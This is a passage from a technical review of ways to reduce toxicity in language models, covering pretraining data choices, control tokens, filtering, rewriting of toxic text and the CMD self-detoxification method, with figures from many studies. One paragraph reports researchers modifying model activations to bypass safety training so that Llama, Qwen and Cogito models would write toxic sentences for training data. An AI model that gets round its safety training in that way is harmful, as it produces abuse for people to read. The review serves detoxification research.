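| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
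| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model when neither is treated, but less toxic in every row where a treatment is applied. Prompting and steering act while the model is in use. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and DPO, a method that trains on preference pairs, change the weights beforehand, and the last two rows show that the benefit appears with them too. The gain is slight with fine-tuning and large with DPO, where toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts falls to 13.02 with 4chan data and only to 29.67 without. Adding 4chan data therefore reduces toxicity only if some later step follows, and a developer who released the pretrained model as it was would have released a more toxic one.

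The steering results look weaker after accounting for loss. Steering of the same strength disturbs the 4chan model more, so comparing rows with similar losses is fairer. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) gives 14.28 and strong steering of the clean model (loss 2.88) gives 13.33, so the 4chan model no longer has an advantage. On ToxiGen its advantage remains large, at 8.19 against 19.82.

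Adding toxic text helps only up to a point. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues call the highest share they tested exaggerated and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. They tested only small models, and they added text from a separate forum to a clean corpus, which is not quite the same as leaving C4's own toxic pages in.

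### Labelling flagged text instead of removing it

Labelling offers another way to learn from toxic text without imitating it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gave it a fairer test than GPT-2 had offered. They pretrained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, after scoring every sentence with Detoxify. Besides ordinary pretraining, they tried several ways to use the scores:

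- Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the others until the model had seen the same number of tokens.
- Conditional training, their name for labelling, put a "good" or "bad" control token before each sentence.
- Unlikelihood training treated clean sentences as usual, but for each token in a flagged sentence it maximised log(1 − p) instead of log p, which makes that token less probable.
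- Two weighted methods, which they borrowed from reinforcement learning, made toxic sentences count for less. The simpler one multiplied each sentence's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is minus the toxicity score and β sets the strength.

Conditional training gave the best balance between low toxicity and language ability. It reduced the average toxicity of the model's unprompted text to 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the model averaged 71.4 after fine-tuning, close to the 72.1 of ordinary pretraining. Filtering also did well, averaging 71.0. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially and resisted hostile prompts best, but it did badly at general language tasks.

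The weighted methods barely reduced toxicity. In the toxicity experiment β was 1, so under the simpler method a sentence with the highest possible toxicity score still counted 37% (e⁻¹) as much as one with a score of zero.

Three features of the method may explain why control tokens worked here and not for Gehman and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues found the tokens much more effective before each sentence than before each document. They also set the threshold at about 0.0006 on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1, so low that the bad token presumably marked many sentences that nobody would call toxic, and the good token marked text that was cleaner than average. Finally, they used the control tokens from the start of training. When they added them to a model that had already had ordinary pretraining, the model got worse for the first 100 million tokens of further training. Even when they spent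 half of the training budget on labelled text, it did not catch up with a model trained with labels throughout.

When generating text, the developer puts the good token before the prompt and sets the probability of both control tokens to zero, so the model cannot generate the bad token and then continue accordingly. This requires no classifier, so the model runs at its normal speed. Without the good token, the model generates from the whole mixture it learned, including bad sentences.

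A model with this training should also be able to recognise toxicity, at least in principle. Suppose that it gives a sentence four times as much probability after the bad token as after the good one. If the two tokens are equally common in its training data, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | sentence) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

GeDi makes the same calculation with a separate helper model, but here the language model itself supplies both probabilities. Korbak and colleagues measured what their models wrote and how well the models performed on general tasks. Those measurements do not show how accurately this calculation would classify text.

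Their toxicity figures also need some caution. The same Detoxify model labelled the training sentences and scored the results, so a text it misjudged in training would be misjudged again in the test. However, they also tested their models over ten rounds in which another language model, InstructGPT, wrote prompts to provoke offensive replies and built on the most successful ones. Replies to the worst prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the one trained with labels. All the models were still getting worse after the tenth round.

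Labels can also have more than two values or be written in ordinary language. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) tests both. The MEDA method adds the raw toxicity score to each training sample, while INST adds an instruction that indicates whether the sample is toxic. When generating text, the developer starts the prompt with a toxicity score of zero or a statement that the post is non-toxic. INST did better, reducing toxicity probability by up to 61% with no loss of accuracy on five standard tasks. It also improved results on four bias detection tasks by 1.3%, a small sign that labels help models recognise harmful text as well as avoid producing it.

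Li and colleagues included both methods in their comparison. INST reduced toxicity from 41.40 to 18.99 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.15 to 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. MEDA similarly reduced it to 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts. A label at the start of the prompt apparently has less influence when the text after it conflicts with it.

MeCo (2025) conditions on the address of the web page a document came from, which requires no detector. A developer could then put the address of a well-moderated site before each prompt. Gehman and colleagues' tests of CTRL, an older model that learned a different token for each source of its training data, suggest how well this might work. Without a prompt, CTRL wrote far less toxic text with the token for Wikipedia than with the token for general web pages. With a prompt, the advantage was small. Toxicity probability was 0.82 with the Wikipedia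 token against 0.85 with the web token on toxic prompts, and 0.44 against 0.50 on non-toxic ones.

### What developers do now

Toxicity filters used to be less common than quality filters. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models up to 2023, of which only four had a toxicity filter. T5, Chinchilla and BLOOM used simple rules such as word lists, and LaMDA used classifiers. *What Are They Filtering Out?* shows that practice varied widely by 2025.

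The Apertus filter removes 5% of the text in each language. The closest match in the experiments of Longpre and colleagues is a filter with a threshold of 0.9, which removed about 5% of C4. It reduced toxic generation by 9% and toxicity identification by 0.9%. The classifiers and the data differ, but a filter that removes this much text probably reduces both only modestly.

A fixed quota avoids having to compare scores across languages, but it does not adjust for how much of each language's data is toxic. With a 5% quota, if only 0.6% of a language's documents are toxic, at least 88% of those removed will be harmless, however good the classifier is. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents will remain.

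Rathi and Radford (2026) study filtering single tokens rather than whole documents. The simplest token filter would leave a flagged word in the text but exclude it from the loss. The model would still use the word as context for what follows, but would not be trained to produce it. In principle, the model could then keep some ability to recognise toxic language while avoiding writing it, provided that the detector can find the right words. This is hard when the offence lies in the whole sentence.

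*Safety Pretraining* (2025) filters some text, tags some, and uses a language model to rephrase some. For one rephrasing prompt, the model has to write a conversation in which a parent explains a very sensitive topic to a middle-school-aged child. The conversation must keep all the original ideas, but the parent rewords harmful content and immediately explains why it is sensitive. Each line must also be safe out of context. That rule suits language model training, since a model trains on every sentence in its data, including an insult that the next sentence condemns.

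## Rewriting toxic passages in training data

Deleting a document removes everything in it, including facts unrelated to its insults. Rewriting replaces the toxic passages and keeps the rest. It also reduces the damage from false alarms, because a rewriter that changes little leaves most of a wrongly flagged document in the corpus.

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, tested how much information survives rewriting. They had Google's language model Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board to remove the toxicity. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, compared with 0.14 for conversations that Gemini invented. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals, while the invented conversations were more repetitive.

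Following the same prompt, Gemini also turned the facts in the messages into quiz questions. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages answered 92% of these questions correctly, more than it had before fine-tuning. This was a fairly easy test, because the model that rewrote the messages also chose which facts to ask about.

Rewriting needs far more computation than filtering. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, it takes about a third as much computation as a full training run on the same data. However, developers can reuse the rewritten corpus, and a small fine-tuned model may be able to do the rewriting.

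### What a rewrite has to achieve

A good rewrite is less toxic than the original, has the same meaning and reads fluently. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, measure these qualities with three automatic scores:

- STA is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier judges non-toxic.
- SIM is the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, with 1 for identical texts.
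- FL is the share of rewrites that another classifier judges fluent.

The joint score is the product of non-toxicity (STA), similarity (SIM) and fluency (FL), J = STA · SIM · FL, so a system cannot make up for failing at one by excelling at the others. A program that copies every sentence unchanged gets 1.0 for similarity and 0.91 for fluency, but only 0.02 for non-toxicity, so its joint score is also 0.02.

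Even a mild sentence, such as "your types of examples are idiotic" from the ParaDetox test set, can be hard to rewrite. Deleting the insult leaves "your types of examples are", which is harmless but incomplete. CondBERT masks the words that a classifier associates with toxicity and has BERT fill the gaps. It produced "your types of examples are very interesting", which is fluent but turns criticism into praise. The words around the gap barely indicate what the writer thought of the examples.

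A paraphraser generates a new sentence from the whole original. BART, a language model first trained to restore damaged text, produced "Your types of examples are not good" after training on human rewrites. ParaGeDi, which steers a paraphraser much as GeDi steers a language model, produced "Your types of examples are weird". But paraphrasing can change any part of a sentence, including its meaning. ParaGeDi's version of another writer's obscene refusal to do as they were told included "I'll do what you say".

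Logacheva and colleagues also had people judge 200 rewrites from each system. BART met all three demands in 76% of them, ParaGeDi in 37%, simple deletion in 21% and CondBERT in 15%. CondBERT and ParaGeDi had the same automatic joint score, 0.62, and across the systems that score barely correlated with the human judgements. A developer who relied on the score could easily choose a rewriter that distorts the corpus.

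### Learning from human rewrites

The BART model was trained on the ParaDetox dataset, which pairs toxic sentences with rewrites by crowd workers. Logacheva and colleagues began with 21,000 sentences from Jigsaw's comment data, Reddit and Twitter. Workers rewrote each sentence or explained why they could not. In separate tasks, workers judged whether the rewrite kept the meaning and whether any offence remained, and writers were paid only for rewrites that passed both checks. The project produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences for about $812.

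The workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, often deleting or replacing a swear word. Some also replaced neutral words such as "dead" with euphemisms. A model trained on these rewrites may therefore tone down text that merely mentions a sensitive topic.

Other sentences have no acceptable rewrite. In "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", both the content and the wording are insulting, so a polite version would mean something else. ParaDetox leaves such sentences out. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which adds data in five more languages, covers only vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hate. Datasets like these therefore offer little guidance on rewriting hate speech, which a developer may most want to remove.

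### Finding toxic words through disagreement

In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) address subtler toxicity without using paired toxic and non-toxic sentences. They fine-tune one copy of BART on a million non-toxic comments and another on 100,000 toxic ones. Their method, MaRCo, then rewrites a sentence in two steps.

First, it hides one token at a time and has both copies predict what is missing. If P⁺ is the non-toxic copy's prediction and P⁻ the toxic copy's, their disagreement is

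d = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺), where KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(x) · log(A(x) / B(x))

The disagreement is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. MaRCo divides each token's disagreement by the average and masks the tokens for which the result exceeds a threshold.

Second, an unmodified BART writes the new sentence, using the original as input. The two fine-tuned copies get only the masked version. MaRCo combines the three models' scores for each possible next token as z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻, where z comes from the unmodified model, z⁺ and z⁻ come from the fine-tuned copies, and the α values set how much weight each copy gets. The unmodified model tends to copy its input, so a masked word returns unless the copies' scores differ enough to outweigh that tendency. Masking a harmless word by mistake in the first step therefore doesn't always change the sentence.

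Because the disagreement depends on context, MaRCo can find words that would not appear on a list of insults. In a sentence alluding to slavery through cotton picking, it replaced "cotton" with "up", while CondBERT and ParaGeDi kept the word. On quotations from a blog about microaggressions, it lowered the average Perspective score from 0.27 to 0.14, about as much as CondBERT did. Across three datasets, however, human raters picked MaRCo's rewrite as the less toxic one 2.2 times as often as they picked CondBERT's.

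It is less certain whether rewriting preserves the meaning. One of MaRCo's rewrites changes "talk like a white person" to "talk like a good person", which removes the racial stereotype but also changes the advice. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the toxic part of a sentence's meaning from the part worth keeping.

### When no rewrite can keep the meaning

*DetoxLLM: A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) adds a check for sentences that cannot be detoxified without changing their meaning. The researchers had ChatGPT write non-toxic versions of toxic posts and toxic versions of non-toxic ones, then used several classifiers to discard doubtful pairs. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the remaining pairs to explain why a text is toxic before rewriting it.

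The model always produces a harmless version. A separate BERT classifier compares it with the original and warns the user if the meaning has changed. This classifier was right 83% of the time on a mixture of texts that could and could not be detoxified. A developer preparing a corpus could delete the texts that trigger the warning, or keep them with a control token.

Khondaker and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on ParaDetox, and comparing this model with DetoxLLM shows the trade-off between removing toxicity and keeping the meaning. On posts from several platforms, the ParaDetox model made 73% of texts non-toxic, with a similarity of 0.85, while DetoxLLM made 96% non-toxic, with a similarity of only 0.58. General chat models did worse than either because they often refused the task. LLaMA-2's chat version scored 98% for non-toxicity but 0.20 for similarity, since a refusal is non-toxic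 but keeps little of the original text's meaning.

### Toxic text written by models

Human rewrites are scarce, and *Text Detoxification* (2025) warns that the rewrites in public datasets often depart from the original writer's stance. A language model can supply more pairs of toxic and neutral sentences by writing toxic versions of neutral ones, as ChatGPT did for part of DetoxLLM's data. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether such text can replace toxic text written by people.

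Researchers modified the activations of models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito families to bypass the models' safety training. The models then wrote toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox and of negative reviews from SST-2, a sentiment dataset. The researchers trained a BART model on each set of original and toxic pairs and tested it on real toxic sentences from ParaDetox.

| Toxic half of the training pairs | Joint score | Different insults in training data | Different insults left after rewriting the test set |
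|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| Written by models from ParaDetox sentences | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 | 36–45 |
| Written by models from SST-2 reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 | 40–49 |

Every detoxifier trained on model-written toxicity did worse than the one trained on human data, by up to a third. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to the narrow vocabulary of the model-written text. The larger Qwen3 model used one swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared about 6,000 times.

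Vocabulary cannot explain everything, though, because the SST-2 sets contained more distinct insults on average than the model-written ParaDetox sets, yet produced much worse detoxifiers. Their similarity scores were particularly low, and Pletenev and colleagues note that adding insults to an already negative review often distorts its meaning. The ParaDetox sets also had the advantage of resembling the test sentences. The reverse arrangement, which pairs real toxic sentences with model-written neutral versions, is more promising and can work about as well as fully human pairs, according to Pletenev and colleagues.

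### The HSPD pipeline

HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification), which *Detoxification for LLM* introduced in April 2026, also starts from toxic text written by people and has a model rewrite it. The aim is a corpus that can replace the original in training. Its source was DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier, limited here to hate about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The pipeline has five steps:

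1. A prompt asks Qwen2.5-3B, a general language model, to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". It gives one example, in which "a terrible fact" becomes "a bad fact", and supplies the opening words of the answer, which probably makes a refusal less likely.
2. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the original hate speech, so that it favours the words found there.
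3. As the larger model writes, *soft contrastive decoding* lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly by comparison.
4. The pipeline draws three rewrites at each of six temperatures between 0.6 and 1.5, which makes 18 candidates. A higher temperature gives improbable tokens a better chance.
5. It ranks the candidates by toxicity and similarity to the original, and keeps the best.

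The third step first measures the distance δ between the two models' predictions for the next token, and converts it into a strength α:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the models agree, α is 0, and it approaches 1 as they diverge. For each token i, the pipeline then computes how much more the toxic model favours it than the larger model does:

dᵢ = log p_toxic(i) − log p_base(i)

It ignores tokens with a negative dᵢ and selects the k tokens with the largest values. Here k is α times the size of the vocabulary, but at least 10 and at most half the vocabulary. If sᵢ is the larger model's raw score for a selected token and tᵢ is the toxic model's, the new score is

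sᵢ′ = sᵢ − α · |tᵢ|

All other scores stay the same. Suppose δ = 1, so α ≈ 0.41, and an insult scores 5 in the larger model and 8 in the toxic one. Its new score is 5 − 0.41 · 8 ≈ 1.7, while a neutral word that scores 4 and is not selected stays at 4. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so the insult goes from 2.7 times as probable as the neutral word to about a tenth as probable.

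The ranking in the last step uses

Score = λ · (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) · similarity

with λ = 0.5. Detoxify supplies the toxicity score, and an embedding model supplies the similarity. A rewrite with toxicity 0.02 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.89, so it beats a closer rewrite with toxicity 0.30 and similarity 0.95, which scores 0.825. The formula has no term for fluency, the third demand on a rewrite.

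Some of the published rewrites are poor. A claim that Jews are in charge, phrased with a slur, becomes "the Jews have taken control", which removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. An obscene complaint about foreigners becomes "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses its meaning. HSPD has no equivalent of DetoxLLM's warning, so it keeps a rewrite even when every candidate is bad.

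### What models learned from the rewritten text

The HSPD researchers fine-tuned four existing models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then used ToxiGen prompts to test the models on the four kinds of hate in the training data and on a fifth, hate about disability, that was not in it. They scored the continuations with Detoxify, which they had also used to rank the rewrites. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Each cell shows the original model's score, then the fine-tuned model's.

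| Model | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability, disability | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 31.8 → 30.8 | 17.5 → 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 40.9 → 38.6 | 7.5 → 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.77 → 0.21 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 34.1 → 32.8 | 16.7 → 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.18 | 0.56 → 0.15 | 39.3 → 35.1 | 10.7 → 25.0 |

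The paper's abstract reports that GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20. The starting figures are actually the scores of the best competing methods, including UniDetox, which fine-tunes models on synthetic non-toxic text. The unmodified GPT2-XL scored 0.54 on both measures, so its toxicity fell by more than the abstract suggests.

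All four models wrote much less toxic text without any detector attached, including on the category missing from the training data. Toxicity probability also fell in two newer base models, from 0.39 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.55 to 0.20 for LLaMA3.1-8B, and each lost about three points on MMLU. Falcon-7B lost over a quarter of its margin above guessing on MMLU, though the losses in the table look small. Perplexity rose for all four models, and their continuations became less varied.

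Soft contrastive decoding accounts for most of the effect on GPT2-XL. In a separate comparison, rewrites made with the prompt alone reduced the model's toxicity probability only to 0.48, and adding soft contrastive decoding reduced it to 0.26. For LLaMA2-7B, the prompt alone reduced it to 0.25. Ordinary contrastive decoding, which compares the same two models at a fixed strength, reduced it to 0.15, slightly lower than HSPD's 0.16, so the soft version is not clearly better.

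The experiment used the 640 rewritten hate speech texts to fine-tune models that had already learned from ordinary web text, including toxic pages. This changed how the models wrote, but none of the comparison models was fine-tuned on ordinary polite text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required rewritten hate speech.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, pretrained small BERT-like models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender swapped. This clearly reduced bias, while adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced it only slightly. They measured bias by how often a model preferred stereotyped sentences to their opposites. The result suggests that editing a corpus before pretraining can change the biases a model learns, but it does not show how much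 toxic text the model would write.

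## Training a model to carry out the detector's steps itself

Fine-tuning on rewritten text shows a model only the finished rewrites, not which words the detector flagged or what replaced them. Tang and colleagues also train the model on the flagging and rewriting steps in CMD (Context-aware Model self-Detoxification), whose final version they published in 2024. They use a span detector only to help build the training examples. The trained model marks the toxic words in a context, writes a harmless version, and continues that version instead of the original.

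The context is rewritten first so that the model can stay on the subject without being toxic. A model tends to fit its text to the context, while methods such as GeDi and DExperts push it away from what a toxic context suggests. In *Detoxify Language Model Step-by-Step*, the first version of the same work, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity between toxic prompts and their continuations. It was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 for unmodified models, but between 0.2 and 0.6 under GeDi and DExperts, which reduced toxicity partly by changing the subject.

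### What models could do without training

Prompting alone was not enough to get models to find and rewrite toxic passages. When Tang and colleagues gave models four worked examples, they found only from 3.8% (GPT2-XL) to 13.1% (Mistral-7B-Instruct) of the toxic segments.

The first version of the work used an easier test, in which models judged whole comments from Jigsaw's data. LLaMA-7B recognised 99.6% of the harmless comments but only 29.2% of the toxic ones, so it called most comments of both kinds harmless. Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning, recognised 93.8% of the harmless comments and 82.1% of the toxic ones. Instruction tuning probably improved Alpaca's ability to answer the question more than its knowledge of abuse. But a failure to follow instructions can't fully explain the results of the segment test, because Mistral-7B-Instruct was also instruction-tuned.

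Training a model to produce less toxic text did not make it better at recognising toxicity either. GPT2-XL recognised 23.3% of the toxic comments before SGEAT, which fine-tunes a model on its own least toxic text, and only 6.6% afterwards.

The models also had trouble rewriting toxic text, and tended to continue it when Tang and colleagues told them to make it harmless.

### Segment-CNN, the span detector

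Perspective API could have marked the toxic segments, but someone would first have had to split every text into pieces and send each piece to the service. Tang and colleagues therefore trained their own detector, Segment-CNN, to imitate Perspective's scores. It works in three stages:

1. BERT turns the text into a vector for each token, and one output layer gives a toxicity score for the whole text.
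2. A convolutional layer, a small filter that slides along the text, combines neighbouring vectors into one vector per segment. The segments are two words long.
3. A small network gives each segment its own toxicity score.

Perspective supplied the labels for both kinds of score, on 10,000 comments from Jigsaw's data. For a text with n segments, the training loss is

L = CE(text) + (1/n) · Σ αᵢ · CE(segment i)

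where CE is the cross-entropy between the detector's score and Perspective's. The weight αᵢ is 2 for toxic segments and 1 for the others. Suppose that Perspective gives an insult 0.9 and the detector gives it 0.3. The cross-entropy is 1.12, which the weight doubles to 2.24. The opposite mistake, a score of 0.7 for a harmless segment labelled 0.1, also has a cross-entropy of 1.12 but counts only once. The detector therefore has more reason to avoid misses than false alarms.

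The threshold has a similar effect. The first version counted a segment as toxic if it scored 0.3 or higher, well below the 0.5 that most studies use. The researchers also inserted toxic segments at random places in the training comments. This gave the detector more insults to learn from, but often in places where no writer would have put them.

They chose two-word segments after comparing several lengths, and also tried ChatGPT as the detector. Each row gives the text's similarity to the original and its toxicity after masking.

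| Segments chosen by | Similarity to the original | Toxicity score after masking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.889 | 0.220 |
| Segment-CNN, one word | 0.831 | 0.202 |
| Segment-CNN, two words | 0.812 | 0.170 |
| Segment-CNN, three words | 0.734 | 0.145 |

Masking longer segments removes more toxic text but also more harmless text. Two-word segments are a compromise, but they limit what the detector can find. Like a word list, it would probably miss "nobody would miss you", because no two neighbouring words in it are toxic on their own. The score for the whole text might show that it is toxic, but the segment scores determine what is masked. The model will therefore learn mostly from examples in which explicit words are masked.

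### From a toxic prompt to a training example

The training set has 15,000 examples based on RealToxicityPrompts, 10,000 of them with toxic contexts and 5,000 with harmless ones. For each toxic context, the procedure is as follows:

1. Segment-CNN marks the toxic segments, and a placeholder replaces each of them.
2. GENIUS, a language model that builds full text from fragments, fills the gaps. If the result is still toxic or has strayed from the original meaning, GENIUS tries again, up to five times in all. After that, the researchers discard the example.
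3. The model that is going to be trained continues the harmless context several times.
4. Perspective scores the continuations. The least toxic one becomes the target, and the toxic ones become negative examples.

The instructions that Tang and colleagues published with their code add two more checks with Perspective, one after masking and one after refilling. Perspective is therefore used to train the detector, check the edited text, choose the continuations and evaluate the finished model. The published sample command for the third step generates only one continuation per prompt, so anyone who copies it unchanged will have no alternatives to choose from and no negatives to contrast with the target.

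The researchers then join the pieces into one text with fixed phrases between them. The middle column below describes what the model learns to write, and the right-hand column gives an invented example.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user's text | Only an idiot would park there, because |
| Verdict | Whether the context is toxic | The context is toxic. |
| Masked context | The context without its toxic segments | Only ____ would park there, because |
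| Rewritten context | The same text with the gaps filled | Only a careless driver would park there, because |
| Continuation | The least toxic candidate | the street is too narrow for a bus to pass. |

When the context in a training example is harmless, the continuation comes right after the verdict. These examples teach the model to leave harmless contexts unchanged. When the model is used, the developer supplies the context and the model writes everything after it, including the verdict.

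### What each part of the loss teaches

CMD trains the model with two terms:

L = L_CE + L_contrast

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy over the tokens of the training text, which includes the verdict, the masked context and the rewrite, but no toxicity scores. The model therefore learns all three parts by predicting the next token. To give the masked context high probability, it has to predict which words Segment-CNN would have removed, so it learns from the detector's decisions.

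Cross-entropy rewards the model for the target continuation, but it does not directly penalise the toxic ones the model might write after a harmless context. The contrastive term does. In its usual form, a contrastive loss is

L_contrast = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ measures how well the context matches the target in the model's internal vectors, s⁻ measures how well it matches each negative, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. With one negative, τ = 1 and s⁺ = s⁻, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If s⁺ rises to 2 and s⁻ falls to 0, the loss drops to 0.13. Training therefore moves the model towards the harmless continuation and away from the toxic one.

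Tang and colleagues trained most of the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For LLaMA-7B, these matrices contain 4.2 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model's size.

### Results without the detector

On toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 80.5% to 17.0% for GPT2-XL and from 79.0% to 6.0% for LLaMA2-7B. Segment-CNN was not running, so the models had to find and replace the toxic words themselves. In the detection test, the trained model found 92.65% of the toxic segments. This model was probably GPT2-XL, since the perplexity in that row of results matches GPT2-XL's, and GPT2-XL found only 3.8% before training.

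The first version of the method had no contrastive term, but Tang and colleagues tried it on more models. The table shows its results with LoRA and the results of the methods they compared it with. Arrows point from the unmodified model's result to the trained model's.

| Model or method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
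| GPT2-XL | 79.8% → 7.8% | 2.2% → 1.4% | 22.3 → 17.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 81.6% → 6.3% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 28.0 → 13.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 77.6% → 5.6% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 20.1 → 18.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 79.7% → 6.7% | 2.2% → 1.1% | 23.3 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 81.4% → 4.7% | 2.1% → 0.9% | 27.3 → 21.8 |
| DExperts | 70.2% | 0.3% | 89.6 |
| GeDi | 72.7% | 0.4% | 235.7 |
| SGEAT | 77.5% | 1.8% | 16.8 |

The method worked on models of very different sizes and made their output more fluent. On toxic prompts it did far better than the other methods, but on non-toxic prompts DExperts and GeDi had lower toxicity scores. The effect also held on WritingPrompts, a collection of story openings, where LLaMA-7B's toxicity probability fell from 3.8% to 1.2%.

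In a later comparison, people judged CMD's text more coherent than DExperts' in 43% of cases and less coherent in 11%. The two were nearly tied on consistency with the context, which rewriting the context was meant to protect. People preferred CMD in 37% of cases and DExperts in 34%.

Some of the first version's success came from writing no continuation. When a rewritten context had too little content left, the training examples ended with a statement that there was no need to continue. In one published case, the prompt was the start of an abusive question, which unmodified LLaMA-7B turned into a complaint about undocumented immigrants. The trained model reduced the prompt to "when are they going to get it" and stopped, which is harmless but leaves the user without a continuation. In a more successful case, Alpaca removed a swear word from a sentence about Jeb Bush leaving a primary campaign,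 kept the news, and went on to mention his poor polling.

The steps do not always hold together. One of GPT2-XL's published outputs declares that the rewritten prompt lacks context and then continues it anyway.

### Why rewriting the context is not enough

If the benefit came entirely from a cleaner context, a developer could get it by putting a separate rewriter in front of an unmodified model. Tang and colleagues built two such pipelines, one using Segment-CNN and GENIUS to rewrite the context and the other using ParaGeDi.

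They illustrate the difference with a sentence that contains a swear word and is about people who have Wikipedia pages. Both pipelines removed the word, but the first pipeline's continuation contained swearing and the second's called people idiots. CMD's continuation was polite. This is only one example, but it is consistent with Gehman and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 often wrote toxic text after harmless prompts. The training has to change the continuation as well as the context.

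It is less clear how much the contrastive term contributes to the reduction. Without it, the first version reached 7.8% on toxic prompts with GPT2-XL, lower than the final version's 17.0%. LLaMA-7B reached 6.7% without it, and the newer LLaMA2-7B reached 6.0% with it. These figures show that most of the reduction is possible with cross-entropy alone. They do not show that the contrastive term did harm, because the first version could also decline to continue, which makes its scores look better.

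The researchers also replaced the whole data-building procedure with ChatGPT, which masked the toxic segments, refilled the gaps and wrote the continuations. In the first version, models trained on this data had slightly lower average toxicity but crossed the 0.5 threshold more often. The table gives results over all prompts. These models used a different kind of added layer than LoRA, so the figures don't match the earlier table exactly.

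| Model | Training data | Toxicity probability | Average toxicity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Segment-CNN procedure | 1.42% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| GPT2-XL | ChatGPT | 4.23% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-7B | Segment-CNN procedure | 1.26% | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-7B | ChatGPT | 4.23% | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The two toxicity measures can disagree if a model usually writes very clean text but sometimes fails to detect an insult and continues with toxic text. The detection results fit this explanation. LLaMA-7B found toxic segments with 94.7% accuracy after training on the Segment-CNN data and 80.0% after training on the ChatGPT data. Some of that gap may come from different masking conventions, though, because ChatGPT masks less text than Segment-CNN does. The Segment-CNN data also had the advantage that its continuations came from the model itself, so training did not have to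 teach the model ChatGPT's style as well.

A model can also learn the rewriting step from human examples. Tang and colleagues trained a model on ParaDetox, and its rewrites overlapped more with the human ones than the original ParaDetox system's did. It scored 71.3 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, while the original system scored 64.5.

### Figures that do not fit together

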